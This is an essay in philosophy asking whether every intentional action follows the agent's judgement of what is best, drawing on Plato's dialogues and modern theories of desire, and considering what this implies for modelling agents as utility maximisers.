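# Whether all action reflects optimising desires, and what this means for modelling agents as utility maximisers

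## What is an optimising desire, and what are the alternatives?

An optimising desire follows the agent's belief about which option is best overall, and shifts to another option when that belief changes. The optimising assumption is the claim that every intentional action expresses such a desire. It goes back to Socrates, who proposes in Plato's *Protagoras* that no one who believes something better is possible "will go on doing what he had been doing" (quoted in Barney, *Plato on the Desire for the Good*). Kampalios (2008), in *Desire and motivation in Plato's republic and a few other dialogues*, explains the underlying theory that nothing can motivate an action unless the agent judges it the best option available. On this view, people act badly because they are mistaken about what is best, not because a rival desire has overpowered them.

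Critics from Plato onwards have replied that some desires, such as a bare craving for drink, take no account of the good. Other desires, perhaps including anger, seem to require thinking their object good without aiming at the best. The dispute matters to economists, decision theorists and anyone else who models agents as maximisers of utility (a numerical measure of what they prefer), because such a model can seem to describe people who always want what they think best. If the optimising assumption is false, a model may predict someone's choices perfectly without showing what she judges best, and some agents may fit no such model at all.

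### Desire, belief and intentional action

A desire is a state of mind with several familiar effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it, dislike being without it, keep thinking about it, and judge that having tea seems good. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The condition about belief excludes mere tics, so a woman who tends to stutter does not thereby count as wanting to stutter. A case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe is harder for the theory to handle. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and out of nerves he starts to serve that way,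 though he has no wish to lose the point.

Rival theories define desire in terms of the good. In the simplest version, to desire something is to believe it good. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold instead that the thing *appears* good to the person who desires it. It can appear good even if that person doesn't believe it is, just as a man can look like Mikhail Gorbachev to someone who doesn't believe he is Gorbachev.

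The choice between these theories affects whether all action could reflect optimising desires. If wanting something were simply believing it good, no desire could outlast that belief, and a craving that does not depend on the merits of its object would be impossible by definition. The action-based theory is the fairer starting point because it leaves the matter open, since a disposition to get a drink may or may not depend on an opinion about drinking.

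On Donald Davidson's influential account, a desire and a belief cause an action together (summarised in Parry, *Choosing and Desire in Plato's Republic 4*). Someone with a general desire for chocolate reaches for the thing on the plate only if she believes it is chocolate, and that belief would not move her if she had no desire for chocolate. By Elizabeth Anscombe's criterion, an action is intentional if the agent has an answer to the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason. *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2013) illustrates this with the question why someone shot the sheriff. A wish to avoid arrest gives a reason, but the pressure of a finger on the trigger does not. The optimising assumption covers only intentional actions, so a blink or a stutter is not evidence against it.

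### Three kinds of desire, and a test

We can sort desires by asking two questions about how they relate to the good. The first is whether the agent would lose the desire if they stopped thinking its object good at all. If so, the second is whether the desire would also shift to something else if the agent came to think that other thing better.

| Kind of desire | Lapses if the agent stops thinking its object good at all? | Moves if the agent comes to think something else better? |
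|---|---|---|
| Optimising | Yes | Yes |
| Good-dependent non-optimising | Yes | No |
| Completely good-independent | No | No |

"Good" here covers more than moral goodness. Barney notes that the good things mentioned in Plato's *Meno* include health, wealth and high office. A drink may seem good merely because it is pleasant. An option can also count as good because it is less bad than the alternatives. A patient who chooses amputation over death wants the operation because it will save her life, and she would stop wanting it if it would not.

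Ruth comes in from a run and pours a glass of water because she thinks that drinking it is the best thing she could do. If she learns that the water is foul and would only harm her, she no longer wants it. If she learns that the water is fine but that she has a blood test in an hour and ought to fast, she wants to wait instead. *Appetitive Desire in Later Plato* (Ganson 2001) describes the desires of reason in Plato's *Republic* in the same way, as always reflecting a valuation of the options, so that a better opinion of an action brings a stronger desire for it. Ruth's throat may still be dry, and she may feel a thirst that doesn't change when she learns about the blood test. That thirst would be a separate desire for the same water. Whether a desire changes with her view of what is best therefore has to be asked of each desire separately, since one person can have several at once.

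Colin craves a whisky. He comes to believe that it will do him no good of any kind, and that he won't even enjoy it, but he craves it as much as before. His desire is completely good-independent, meaning that it neither depends on nor responds to any belief that its object is good.

Parry uses a thirsty man called Tom to separate two meanings of "whatever its merits". Tom may be so thirsty that he wants to drink whether drinking is good or not, in which case he would still want to after learning that it was bad. Or he may simply not have considered whether the drink is good. This second kind of thirst makes no reference to the good, but it might vanish if he found something wrong with the water. The test therefore has to be whether Tom would still want the drink if he concluded that it had nothing to recommend it, since his actual thoughts may not include any view of its merits.

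Daniel believes that a colleague has insulted him in a meeting, and he wants to answer back. When he learns that the remark was about somebody else, he calms down and no longer wants to. Suppose instead that the insult was real, and a friend persuades him that it would be wiser to wait a week and raise it in private. Daniel agrees, but he still wants to answer now. His desire is good-dependent but not optimising, since it persists even though he thinks waiting would be better. It depends on the good through his belief about what happened: he thought that a retort would be deserved, or would restore his standing, only because he believed he had been insulted.

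Plato describes a man much like Daniel. In the *Republic*, as Renaut discusses in *Thumos and doxa as intermediates in the Republic*, a man who believes that someone has wronged him stays angry through hunger and cold until he wins, dies or lets reason calm him. Renaut also discusses Odysseus, who in his anger wants to kill the suitors at once but holds back because of a reasoned judgement, probably to make his revenge more effective.

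Odysseus waits, and Daniel may say nothing, which limits what such cases can prove. The optimising assumption is about actions, so non-optimising desires would not refute it if nobody ever acted on them intentionally. Some readers of Plato attribute roughly this view to him. Parry argues that appetite in the *Republic* offers the soul a motivation, but that when the soul chooses, it chooses what is good. Kampalios argues that appetite cannot normally produce an action without reason, and that in the rare cases where it prevails, the agent acts under compulsion. An opponent of the optimising assumption therefore has to show that people have desires like Colin's or Daniel's and that they sometimes act on them intentionally.

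The terms "good-dependent" and "good-independent" come from Terence Irwin's *Plato's Moral Theory* (1977) and *Plato's Ethics* (1995). The later book, which began as a revision of the earlier one (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, *Irwin, Plato's Ethics*, 1996), presents Plato as denying in the *Republic* that all desires respond to beliefs about the good. Thaler reports in *The Unity of Motivation in Plato's Protagoras and Republic* (2017) that scholars commonly think Plato is correcting the *Protagoras*, where Socrates leaves no room for good-independent desires.

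Later writers have not all used the term in quite the same way. Ganson calls appetites good-independent because they arise without any connection to the agent's value judgements. Parry, discussing Irwin, takes acting without regard to the good to imply that the agent would go ahead even on discovering that the action was not good. A desire can be independent in its origin and still be stopped by such a discovery. For example, a thirst may come from a dry throat rather than any opinion, yet disappear when the agent learns that the only water is foul. The word "completely" is meant to exclude such desires.

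### Seeing something as good and judging it best

The guise of the good is the thesis that people see whatever they desire or intentionally do as good in some respect. It is easily mistaken for the optimising assumption but is much weaker. Daniel sees something good in answering back but thinks waiting would be better. If he answers back anyway, he conforms to the guise of the good but violates the optimising assumption.

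Tenenbaum illustrates the gap with Davidson's principle that anyone who judges one action better than another wants to do it more. If that is true, nobody ever wants one thing more while thinking another better. The guise of the good does not imply this, because two options can both have some merit even when one has more. Davidson admitted that his principle looks false at first, since it seems obvious that people may think one thing better and want another more, but he thought it was true on a natural reading.

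The best argument Tenenbaum can find for Davidson's view is about explanation. When someone judges an option better overall, that judgement normally suffices to explain why she chose it, and we don't need to add that she also felt a strong urge. Tenenbaum thinks this shows at most that, in normal cases, judging an action good overall brings *some* motivation to do it. That is less than Davidson wanted, because the optimising assumption requires this motivation to outweigh any competing motivation.

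The same caution applies to Plato's own texts. The line from the *Protagoras* is comparative, but Barney observes that in most of the relevant passages Socrates does not seem to be discussing comparative or all-things-considered desires. He treats desire as a direct relation between a person and some apparent good, such as power or fame. These passages support the guise of the good but not the optimising assumption.

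Defenders of the guise of the good have, if anything, widened the gap between that view and the claim that desires depend on beliefs about goodness. Gary Watson described a squash player who feels an urge to smash his racket against the opponent who is beating him, and who may see no value whatever in doing so. This looks like a counterexample to the guise of the good. Tenenbaum replies that a desire is an appearance of goodness and need not be a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, and the player's urge can likewise persist against his own opinion. The reply may well work, but the test for good-independence concerns beliefs, so an urge that no change of belief can shift is completely good-independent. A desire can therefore present its object as good and be unaffected by what the agent believes about its goodness.

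### Utility, and what a maximiser maximises

A preference ranks one option above another, such as tea above coffee. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If the agent always knows what she will get, only the order of the numbers matters. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 1.

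When an agent does not know how an option will turn out, the usual model is that she maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a thirsty walker has time to visit either a spring, which has an even chance of being dry, or a tap that always runs warm, but not both. Let cold spring water have a utility of 10, warm tap water 6 and no water 0.

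- Spring: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5
- Tap: 1 × 6 = 6

The walker who maximises expected utility goes to the tap. If the tap water were worth only 4 to her, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the spring would have the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. Under uncertainty, the spacing of the numbers therefore matters as well as their order. Such numbers exist only for patterns of choice that meet certain conditions.

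The numbers in a utility function need not match an agent's judgement of what is best. Suppose that Colin always takes whisky over beer and beer over water, but sincerely judges water the best of the three and whisky the worst. If we assign 3 to whisky, 2 to beer and 1 to water, every choice he makes maximises the function, although it ranks the drinks in the reverse order of his judgement. The optimising assumption is therefore false of Colin, even though his choices all maximise some ranking.

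To get from one to the other, a theorist must also assume that the ranking behind the agent's choices is the agent's ranking of the options as better and worse, and changes when that ranking changes. A record of choices may not be enough to establish this. Ruth and a man who craves water the way Colin craves whisky could make the same choices all summer and share a utility function. The difference between them would show only when they learned something that changed their opinion of the water.

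David Lewis argued that we cannot establish the premise by equating the strength of a desire with the strength of a belief in its object's goodness. He showed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a familiar form of decision theory becomes inconsistent if we add the thesis that a rational person is motivated to make a proposition true to the extent that she believes it good. This is because rational agents in that theory revise their beliefs in one way and their desires in another. Several philosophers have responded by reformulating the thesis, and others doubt that formal decision theory represents the right things to settle a question about desire and goodness. Lewis's target is also narrower than the optimising assumption, which says that desire follows the belief about what is best, not that the two are the same state.

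## Why did Socrates think that people always do what they believe is best?

Three arguments in Plato's dialogues bear on the optimising assumption. In the *Meno*, Socrates argues that nobody desires bad things. In the *Gorgias*, he argues that people who act for an end want the end and not the act. In the *Protagoras*, he argues that nobody takes the worse of two options while believing that the other is better. "Socrates" here means the character in the dialogues. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6*, warns against assuming that this character holds the same views in every dialogue, so each argument has to be assessed separately.

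### The *Meno*: nobody desires what is bad

In Plato's *Meno* (1924, translated by W. R. M. Lamb), Meno defines virtue as desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates takes honourable things to be good things, and replies that everybody desires good things, so this desire cannot make one person more virtuous than another. Meno objects that some people desire bad things. Some of them mistake these things for good ones, he says, but others know that they are bad.

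Suppose that three officials want to take a bribe that will in fact ruin them. Anna thinks the bribe is a good thing. Boris admits that bribes are bad but expects to benefit from this one. Clara knows that it will ruin her and wants it anyway. Socrates' replies to Meno would apply to them as follows:

- Boris doesn't really know that the bribe is bad, because to think that something will benefit you is to think it good. His case is the same as Anna's.
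- Anna desires something she supposes to be good, so what she really desires is the good, although she is wrong about where to find it.
- Clara knows that the bribe will harm her. People are miserable in proportion to the harm they suffer, and miserable people are unhappy. Nobody wants to be unhappy, so nobody like Clara exists.

Meno probably mentions people like Boris because he is using "bad" in a different sense. Wolfsdorf suggests that Meno means what the best sort of people regard as base. A man can know that respectable people despise bribes and still expect to benefit from one.

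The reply to Clara is the most doubtful. As Barney points out, she might want something without wanting the unhappiness it causes. Socrates has to assume that nobody wants a cause without wanting its known effects, which sounds more like advice about how to desire than a description of how people do. His treatment of Anna is also questionable. Barney cites Oedipus, who wants to marry Queen Jocasta but not his mother, though they are the same woman. Socrates in effect describes a desire only in terms that the person who has it would accept, without arguing for this. That matters less here, since an optimising desire depends on what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true.

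Even if every step succeeds, the argument shows only that people do not desire what they think harmful. Someone with two job offers may think that both jobs would be good for her but one would be better. The *Meno* argument does not imply that she must want the better job more, or that she will take it.

### The *Gorgias*: doing what seems best without doing what one wants

Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, admires orators because they can have people killed, banished or stripped of their property, as tyrants can. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they want. Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, trace the dispute to four claims that Polus accepts and cannot hold together:

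- Power is the ability to do what one wants.
- Doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.
- Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the person who does it.
- Power is good for the person who has it.

Together, these claims imply that a foolish tyrant's power is both good and bad for him. Socrates proposes giving up the claim that wanting something is the same as thinking it best.

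In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925, also translated by Lamb), Socrates argues that patients swallow painful medicine to be healthy, and merchants face danger at sea to become wealthy, but they don't want the medicine or the danger for its own sake. Acts such as walking and sailing are in themselves neither good nor bad, and people do them for the sake of something good. In the same way, a ruler puts someone to death because he thinks it is better for himself. He wants to do it if it benefits him, but not if it harms him. So a ruler who kills in the mistaken belief that he will benefit does what he thinks best, but not what he wants.

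Many readers suspect a trick, which Barney locates in the condition "if it benefits him". The tyrant Archelaus would agree that he doesn't want to kill his enemies if it does him no good, meaning that he wouldn't want to unless he expected to benefit. But Socrates applies the condition to the actual result, and concludes that Archelaus never had the desire he claimed to have. Brown and Shaw accept that the argument moves from what seems good to what is good, but they think Socrates can justify the move if "wanting" means what a person would desire on reflection. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, doubts that the passage reveals Socrates' own views on psychology. He reads "everyone desires the good" as a conventional opinion that Socrates borrows to advance the discussion.

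The passage connects action with a judgement about what is better, but this does not establish the optimising assumption. Barney observes that "better" here compares killing someone with not killing him, rather than with some more beneficial alternative. A tyrant might banish a rival because he thinks that is better than leaving him alone, although he thinks buying him off would be better still. His action would fit everything Socrates says to Polus, yet violate the optimising assumption.

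### The *Protagoras*: overcome by pleasure

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates sets out to show that it makes no sense to say that someone knew what was best and was free to do it, but did something else because pleasure overcame him. Most people accept this explanation, and they blame anger, pain, love and fear for similar lapses.

Socrates first asks what makes a pleasure bad. People disapprove of some pleasures of food, drink and sex only because they lead to disease and poverty, which bring pain and take away other pleasures. They approve of painful things such as military training and surgery because these lead to health, safety and wealth, which bring pleasure or relieve pain. Storey argues in *Sex, Wealth, and Courage* that most people do not begin as conscious hedonists. They value health and wealth as means to a good life without asking what such a life consists of, and when Socrates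 presses them, the only answer they can give is pleasure and the absence of pain.

If pleasure is the only good, the words "pleasure" and "good" are interchangeable. The popular explanation then becomes that a man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because he is overcome by something good. Socrates argues that this good must not have been worth the bad that came with it, or the man would not have made a mistake. He also says that one thing can be worth less than another only by being smaller or fewer. Being overcome by pleasure therefore means accepting a larger amount of bad in return for a smaller amount of good, and the pleasure no longer explains why anyone would do that.

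Scholars disagree about what is absurd here. In *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, Wolfsdorf (2006) argues that it is a contradiction. If good overcame the man, his act must have contained more good than bad, but if the act was a mistake, it must have contained more bad than good. Gregory Vlastos, whose view Wolfsdorf rejects, thought the absurdity was psychological, because the man would be knowingly choosing the smaller good. Wolfsdorf's contradiction arises only if "overcome" means "outweighed in value". Most people presumably mean that the pleasure had a stronger pull, which a smaller good could have unless the strength of a desire always matches the person's estimate of value.

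Socrates then considers the objection that a pleasure available now differs from one that comes later. He replies that they can differ only in the amount of pleasure and pain, and that a sensible person would weigh near and distant ones on the same scales. People go wrong because near pleasures look larger than they are, as nearby objects do.

Suppose that a rich dinner will give a guest 4 units of pleasure tonight and 10 units of pain tomorrow. The true balance is −6, and a week earlier she correctly judges that she should refuse. At the table, tomorrow's pain looks like only 3 units. The dinner now seems worth +1, so she eats it, and the next morning she sees the true figures again and regrets it. Her belief about what is best changes, but at each moment she does what she then believes is best.

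The cure is an art of measurement, which would show people the real sizes of pleasures and pains so that appearances no longer misled them. Socrates concludes in Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in Lamb's translation) that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree". He makes the optimising assumption, at least for actions, when he adds that no one who knows or thinks that another possible action is better will carry on with the worse one if he is free to change, and that no one forced to choose between two evils will take the greater when he could take the lesser.

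### The two premises behind the optimising claim

Socrates's conclusion depends on two separate premises. The first is that all goods lie on a single scale, so any two options differ only in how much good they contain. The second is that people are more strongly motivated to take whichever option they think is better.

Martha Nussbaum, in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), stressed that Socrates' argument needs all goods to be measurable on one scale. If someone is choosing between two piles of identical coins, the larger pile contains everything the smaller one does and more, so it is hard to see what could tempt them to take the smaller. But if honour and comfort are different kinds of good, a soldier may judge that it is better to stay than to run away, yet running away offers a comfort that staying doesn't offer at all, so it is no longer absurd to say that comfort overcame him.

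Without the single scale, the optimising assumption might still be true, since the soldier might always do whatever he judged best overall. But Socrates would lose his argument for it. He would also have to explain what happens when someone cannot rank honour against comfort, because there would then be no judgement for desire to follow.

Thaler follows Agnes Callard's suggestion that ordinary people commit themselves to the single scale when they complain that pleasure tempted them away from the good. Callard argues that if they had really thought the good superior in kind to any pleasure, they would have chosen it however attractive the pleasure was. Since they did not, they must have been treating the two as amounts of the same thing. But this assumes that the strength of a temptation reflects how much the agent values its object, which believers in weakness of will deny. A man who thinks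 that no pleasure could justify betraying a friend might still feel strongly tempted to do it. Callard's defence of the single scale therefore relies on the premise about motivation.

Suppose instead that we keep the single scale but drop the premise about motivation. Nearness might then strengthen the guest's desire for dinner without changing her estimate of what dinner is worth. She could correctly calculate the balance as −6 and eat anyway. The art of measurement would make her opinions more accurate, but it would not reliably improve her choices. Socrates could still say that some bad choices come from miscalculation, but not that all of them do.

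Hedonism does not supply the missing premise, because we cannot infer what people will pursue from the claim that pleasure is the only good. Socrates says that the greater pleasures are "to be chosen", and some scholars take the Greek to mean that people cannot help choosing them. Wolfsdorf argues that it can mean only that people *should* choose them, since Socrates has not yet said anything about what people inevitably do. The psychological principle comes later, when the sophists simply agree to it.

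Their agreement is less strange than it may look, because earlier Greek writers already treated self-harming action as abnormal, as Barney shows. When the warrior Glaucus swaps gold armour for bronze in the *Iliad*, Homer explains that the gods took away his wits. In a speech by the sophist Gorgias, the hero Palamedes says that people do everything either to gain some profit or to escape a loss. These precedents help explain why Socrates could treat the pursuit of the good as common ground. They give much less support to the claim that people always pursue the *best*, because someone who settles for a smaller profit is still acting for profit.

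### Is desire for the good or for the best?

Barney distinguishes two claims in these dialogues. The Appearance thesis is that people desire only what seems good to them. The Reality thesis is that they desire only what really is good. The two appear to conflict over Archelaus. According to the Appearance thesis, he desires power because he wrongly thinks it is good, while according to the Reality thesis he cannot desire it at all, since power without wisdom is not good.

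She solves this by treating the Reality thesis as a clarification of the Appearance thesis. A diner who reaches for the salt, thinking it is the pepper, is trying to get pepper. Similarly, someone who pursues an apparent good is trying to get something really good, and fails if it turns out to be bad. Archelaus has the desires he says he has, but satisfying them does not get him what he was aiming at. On this reading, a desire is an impulse to get something, not a belief, and it arises only because the person has first found that thing good in some way, for example as pleasant, honourable or liberating.

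Neither thesis says that people desire the best. That fits Barney's point that most of the passages concern single attractions, not comparisons. Meno never suggests that people want wealth or office only after working out what would make their whole lives go best. As far as Barney can tell, Plato never claims that people desire everything they believe good, or that the strength of a desire always matches how good they think its object is. For example, a guest at a tyrant's banquet may believe that fish delicacies are very good but have no desire for them by the fifteenth course.

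If Barney is right, the desires in most of these passages are good-dependent but need not be optimising, like Daniel's wish to answer back. Her reading also allows desires to conflict, as long as each depends on some favourable belief about its object.

She admits that people can easily slip from thinking something good to thinking it better than an alternative, and then to thinking it best, especially when deciding what to do. Her case is strong for the *Meno* and the *Gorgias*, but Socrates still makes the optimising claim in the comparative lines of the *Protagoras*, where he states it most plainly.

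### One desire for happiness

Other scholars think that Socrates recognises only one basic desire, the desire for happiness. Singpurwalla (2006) reports in *Reasoning with the Irrational* that Terry Penner, the best-known defender of this view, holds that for Socrates every desire is a desire for the best option available in the circumstances. A person's beliefs then direct this desire towards a particular act. Penner argues that parents want what really is best for their children, even if that differs from what the parents think is best, and he sees no reason why people should not want the same for themselves.

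Reshotko (2012), in *Socratic Eudaimonism and Natural Value*, develops a similar account. She takes the pursuit of happiness to be a law of nature, like the fall of objects towards the centre of the earth. In her example, a person eats a very hot chilli pepper and drinks water to stop the burning, but the water spreads the oil and makes the pain worse. On her reading of Socrates, the person wanted to drink whatever would actually reduce the pain. They never wanted to drink water, but chose it because of a false belief.

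This makes the *Gorgias* easier to understand, because the tyrant too has a real desire that his action fails to satisfy. It also makes all action optimising, although in an unusual way. When the agent's beliefs change, the underlying desire for what is really best stays the same but leads to a different act. If the person with the burning mouth learns that milk works better, she will reach for milk. Reshotko notes that her account requires all goods to be commensurable, so it also depends on the premise that goods lie on one scale.

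Terence Irwin's version refers to belief instead of fact. In the passage that Singpurwalla quotes, Irwin says that a Socratic agent wants a thing for its contribution to the final good, and stops wanting it once she no longer believes that it contributes. Taken literally, this still doesn't imply that she optimises. A second-best job may contribute to her happiness, so she could go on wanting it while believing that another job would contribute more. To exclude this, Irwin would have to say that she wants only what she believes contributes *most*.

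Barney objects that the single desire is an implausible picture of how people want things. We sometimes want something "whatever it may turn out to be", as when a visitor wants to eat at the best restaurant in Chinatown without knowing which one that is, but such desires feel different from ordinary ones. She also points out that Socrates, at the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*, leaves it to the gods to decide which external goods are right for him. She thinks wanting the good in this open-ended way is an ideal of humility that Socrates recommends, not the form that every human desire already takes.

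### Other motives in the *Protagoras*

Even the comparative principle in the *Protagoras* may leave room for desires that do not follow the agent's judgement. Singpurwalla points out that Socrates denies only that people *act* against their beliefs about what is best, not that they have desires that conflict with those beliefs. She thinks his account of error requires such desires. Eyesight explains why a near object looks larger than a distant one, but pleasures have no visible size. The most likely reason tonight's dinner seems so valuable is that the guest already wants it so much. Her desire would then distort her judgement, and she would act on that distorted judgement.

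Singpurwalla also appeals to what weakness of will feels like. People are often ashamed while they are doing the thing they disapprove of, and afterwards they say "I did know better", which is not how they talk about an ordinary miscalculation. She therefore takes irrational desires to be evaluations of a kind that resist reasoning but can still respond to it. This fits the experience better than a simple change of opinion does. It also puts pressure on Socrates' conclusion, since a person who feels ashamed at the time seems not to have lost the better judgement entirely. (Whether anyone really acts against such a judgement is the problem of akrasia.)

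Storey thinks that Socrates' claim does extend to desires. Later in the dialogue, Socrates defines fear as the expectation of something bad, which makes fear depend on a belief about value. Storey argues that, unless fear is a special case, Socrates would say the same about appetite and anger.

Hunger may be a better candidate for an exception than anger. Thaler contrasts a craving for sweet cake with the simple need to eat. Someone who often gives in to cake shows that he values the pleasures of taste, and he might crave it less if he came to understand the value of moderation. No amount of philosophy will stop a starving person from wanting food. Thaler concludes that the argument about pleasure covers only motives that express a person's values, and that it does not tell us what to say about someone who cannot resist an extreme thirst. (Thirst is also the example that Plato uses when he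 divides the soul in the *Republic*.)

The difficulty for Thaler is that the principle Socrates states at the end applies to anyone who is free to do what he thinks better, with no exception for bodily need. If a desperately thirsty man drinks while believing that he should not, Socrates must say either that the man was not free or that, while he was drinking, he believed it was best.

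## Can a desire take no account of what is good?

In Book 4 of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that the soul has parts, using the example of people who are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. He remarks along the way that thirst is a desire for drink, not for *good* drink. Many readers think Plato is admitting desires that ignore the good altogether. If such desires exist, and people intentionally act on them, the optimising assumption is false.

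### The thirsty person who refuses to drink

The argument starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. If something seems to break this rule, we must have overlooked a difference. The opposites may occur at different times, as when someone wavers quickly between two attitudes. They may relate to different objects, as when a desire for champagne conflicts with a desire for a martini (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*). Otherwise, the thing must do or undergo them in different respects.

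Socrates explains this last possibility with physical examples, which Price (2008) examines closely in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*. A man who stands still while moving his hands is at rest in one part and in motion in another. A spinning top is still along its axis while its circumference turns. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls with the other.

Before he applies the principle to the soul, Socrates says that thirst by itself is a desire for drink, not for hot or cold drink, or for a lot or a little. If the thirsty person is also hot, the heat makes him want a cold drink. Socrates then warns against the objection that everyone desires good things, so thirst must be for good drink. He answers by comparing thirst to knowledge. Knowledge in general is of whatever can be known, and it becomes a particular kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of house-building,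 only when it has a particular kind of object. In the same way, thirst by itself is for drink, not for good drink.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The soul of a thirsty person, so far as it is thirsty, wants only to drink.
2. Some thirsty people are nevertheless unwilling to drink.
3. Something therefore pulls them towards the drink while something holds them back from it, and these are opposites.
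4. Nothing can do opposites with the same part of itself, at the same time and about the same thing.
5. So what pulls them and what holds them back are different parts of the soul.

Socrates says that these people's refusal comes from calculation and the pull from "affections and diseases", and he names the two parts of the soul reason and appetite. He doesn't give their reason for refusing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a modern example, someone about to have surgery.

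Price mentions the logical objection that wanting to drink contradicts *not* wanting to drink, but does not contradict wanting *not to drink*. Someone who wants to drink and also wants not to drink cannot satisfy both desires, but it is unclear why one undivided soul could not have both. Price finds it plausible that Plato thinks of desire as a kind of movement in the soul. If so, the two desires are opposed in the way that moving forwards and moving backwards are.

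Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that thirst ignores the good. The surgical patient may think a drink would be pleasant but refuse it because drinking before an anaesthetic is dangerous. Her desire to drink and her desire to refuse could then each depend on a belief about something good. Parry reports that Rachana Kamtekar understands the parts of the soul in roughly this way, with reason seeking the overall good and appetite seeking the narrower good of pleasure. The patient's case does show that a desire can persist despite the judgement that another option is better, so her thirst is not an optimising desire. Whether it is also completely good-independent depends on whether it would persist if she saw nothing good in drinking, not even pleasure.

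### Irwin's reading and Parry's objection

Terence Irwin thinks it would survive. He takes the remark that thirst is for drink and not for good drink to mean that appetite is good-independent, and that to oppose appetite is to oppose "acting without regard to the good". Singpurwalla, in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*, describes appetites on this interpretation as feelings that neither arise from our thoughts about what is good nor respond to them. An advantage of this reading is that it makes thirst a natural example for Plato to choose, since people can be thirsty without having an opinion about whether water is good.

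Parry objects that this reading confuses the two kinds of thirst he illustrates with Tom: wanting a drink *without reference to* whether it is good, and wanting it *whether or not* it is good. Socrates has just explained that thirst as such is not for any particular kind of drink. But a thirst for drink whether or not it is good does have a particular kind of object, because it is for drink even if the drink is bad. So this cannot be the thirst Socrates is describing.

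Parry adds that only the second kind of thirst could defeat a person's judgement that it would be better not to drink. He concludes that Socrates is not trying to show that appetite can overpower reason. To support his view that the soul chooses between the motives its parts offer, he points out that Socrates changes his imagery halfway through. At first something drags the thirsty person towards the water like a beast, but later one thing in the soul tells him to drink and another forbids it. In a contest of forces the stronger wins, but someone who hears two conflicting commands has to judge which to follow.

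Parry is right that a desire can leave goodness out of its object without being indifferent to goodness. His further claim, that such a desire could never override a person's judgement, is much less convincing. A smoker craves a cigarette, not "a cigarette even if it is harmful". Her craving may still persist when she learns of the harm, and may be strong enough to make her smoke against her judgement. The object of a desire does not determine how the desire will respond to a change of belief. This also weakens Irwin's case, because "drink, not good drink" describes only what thirst is for.

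Other passages in the *Republic* suggest that appetites do involve beliefs about value. Singpurwalla points out that in Book 8, Socrates describes a man whose appetites fill him with false beliefs about what is valuable. Socrates also criticises another man for restraining his appetites by force and fear instead of persuading them that it would be better not to act. If argument can change an appetite, that appetite is not completely good-independent. However, Socrates counts many things as appetites, even a love of money and an occasional enthusiasm for philosophy, and persuasion might work on those but not on thirst.

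Plato's late dialogue the *Philebus* offers better support for good-independent desires, although in it Plato corrects his earlier account of thirst. Ganson explains that thirst is now a desire for the filling that drink causes. The body loses fluid, which the person feels as pain. The pain reminds the person of the opposite process, being filled, which the person then desires. Each step requires only sensation and memory. In another late dialogue, the *Timaeus*, Plato denies that the appetitive part of the soul has any beliefs. The gods designed thirst to keep the body healthy, but a thirsty person wants the pleasure of being filled and need not know what thirst is for.

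Unlike the argument in *Republic* 4, this account explains how a desire could arise without any opinion about its merits. An opinion acquired later might still end the desire.

### "Every soul pursues the good"

Irwin's reading also has to account for a passage in Book 6 (505d–e), where Socrates says that many people are content with things that merely seem just or beautiful, but nobody is content with things that merely seem good. He adds that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake. If that includes drinking, then either thirst aims at the good after all or nobody acts on thirst alone. Hunger and thirst are Plato's standard examples of desire, so it would be odd if they were exceptions to what he says about desire in general. Vogt (2017) starts from this puzzle in *Plato on Hunger and Thirst*.

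Barney describes two weaker readings of the passage. "Every soul" could mean every *human* soul, in which case Socrates might be talking only about the desires of reason. Or "does everything" could be an idiom, as in "she would do anything for her children". Barney considers both readings possible but less natural than the plain one, on which all our desires aim at the good.

Parry offers a third solution. Socrates says that the *soul* does everything for the sake of the good, and a soul can do that even if its appetites make no reference to the good. Thirst would supply a motive for drinking, but the person would drink only if drinking seemed good. This reading fits both passages. But it implies that nobody in the *Republic* can act on an appetite while judging the action bad, and many scholars think that Leontius does this when he gives in to a desire to look at corpses.

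The passage gives little support to the optimising assumption on any of these readings because, like the arguments in the *Meno* and the *Gorgias*, it connects people's motives with the good but not with the best. If Socrates is right, nobody acts on a craving like Colin's, in which he sees nothing good. But this doesn't rule out acting on a craving like Daniel's, because Daniel sees some good in it.

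### Does every want need a point?

Modern philosophers have argued about the same question without relying on Plato. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who said he wanted a saucer of mud. If we asked what he wanted it for, and he replied that he simply wanted it and that nothing about it was desirable, we would not understand him. Anscombe held that a person who wants something must be able to say what is desirable about it, which she called giving a "desirability characterisation". *The Guise of the Good* (Orsi 2015) traces much of the thesis's appeal to this thought. To explain why someone did something, we have to show how it made sense to *her*, and it seems to follow that she saw something good in it.

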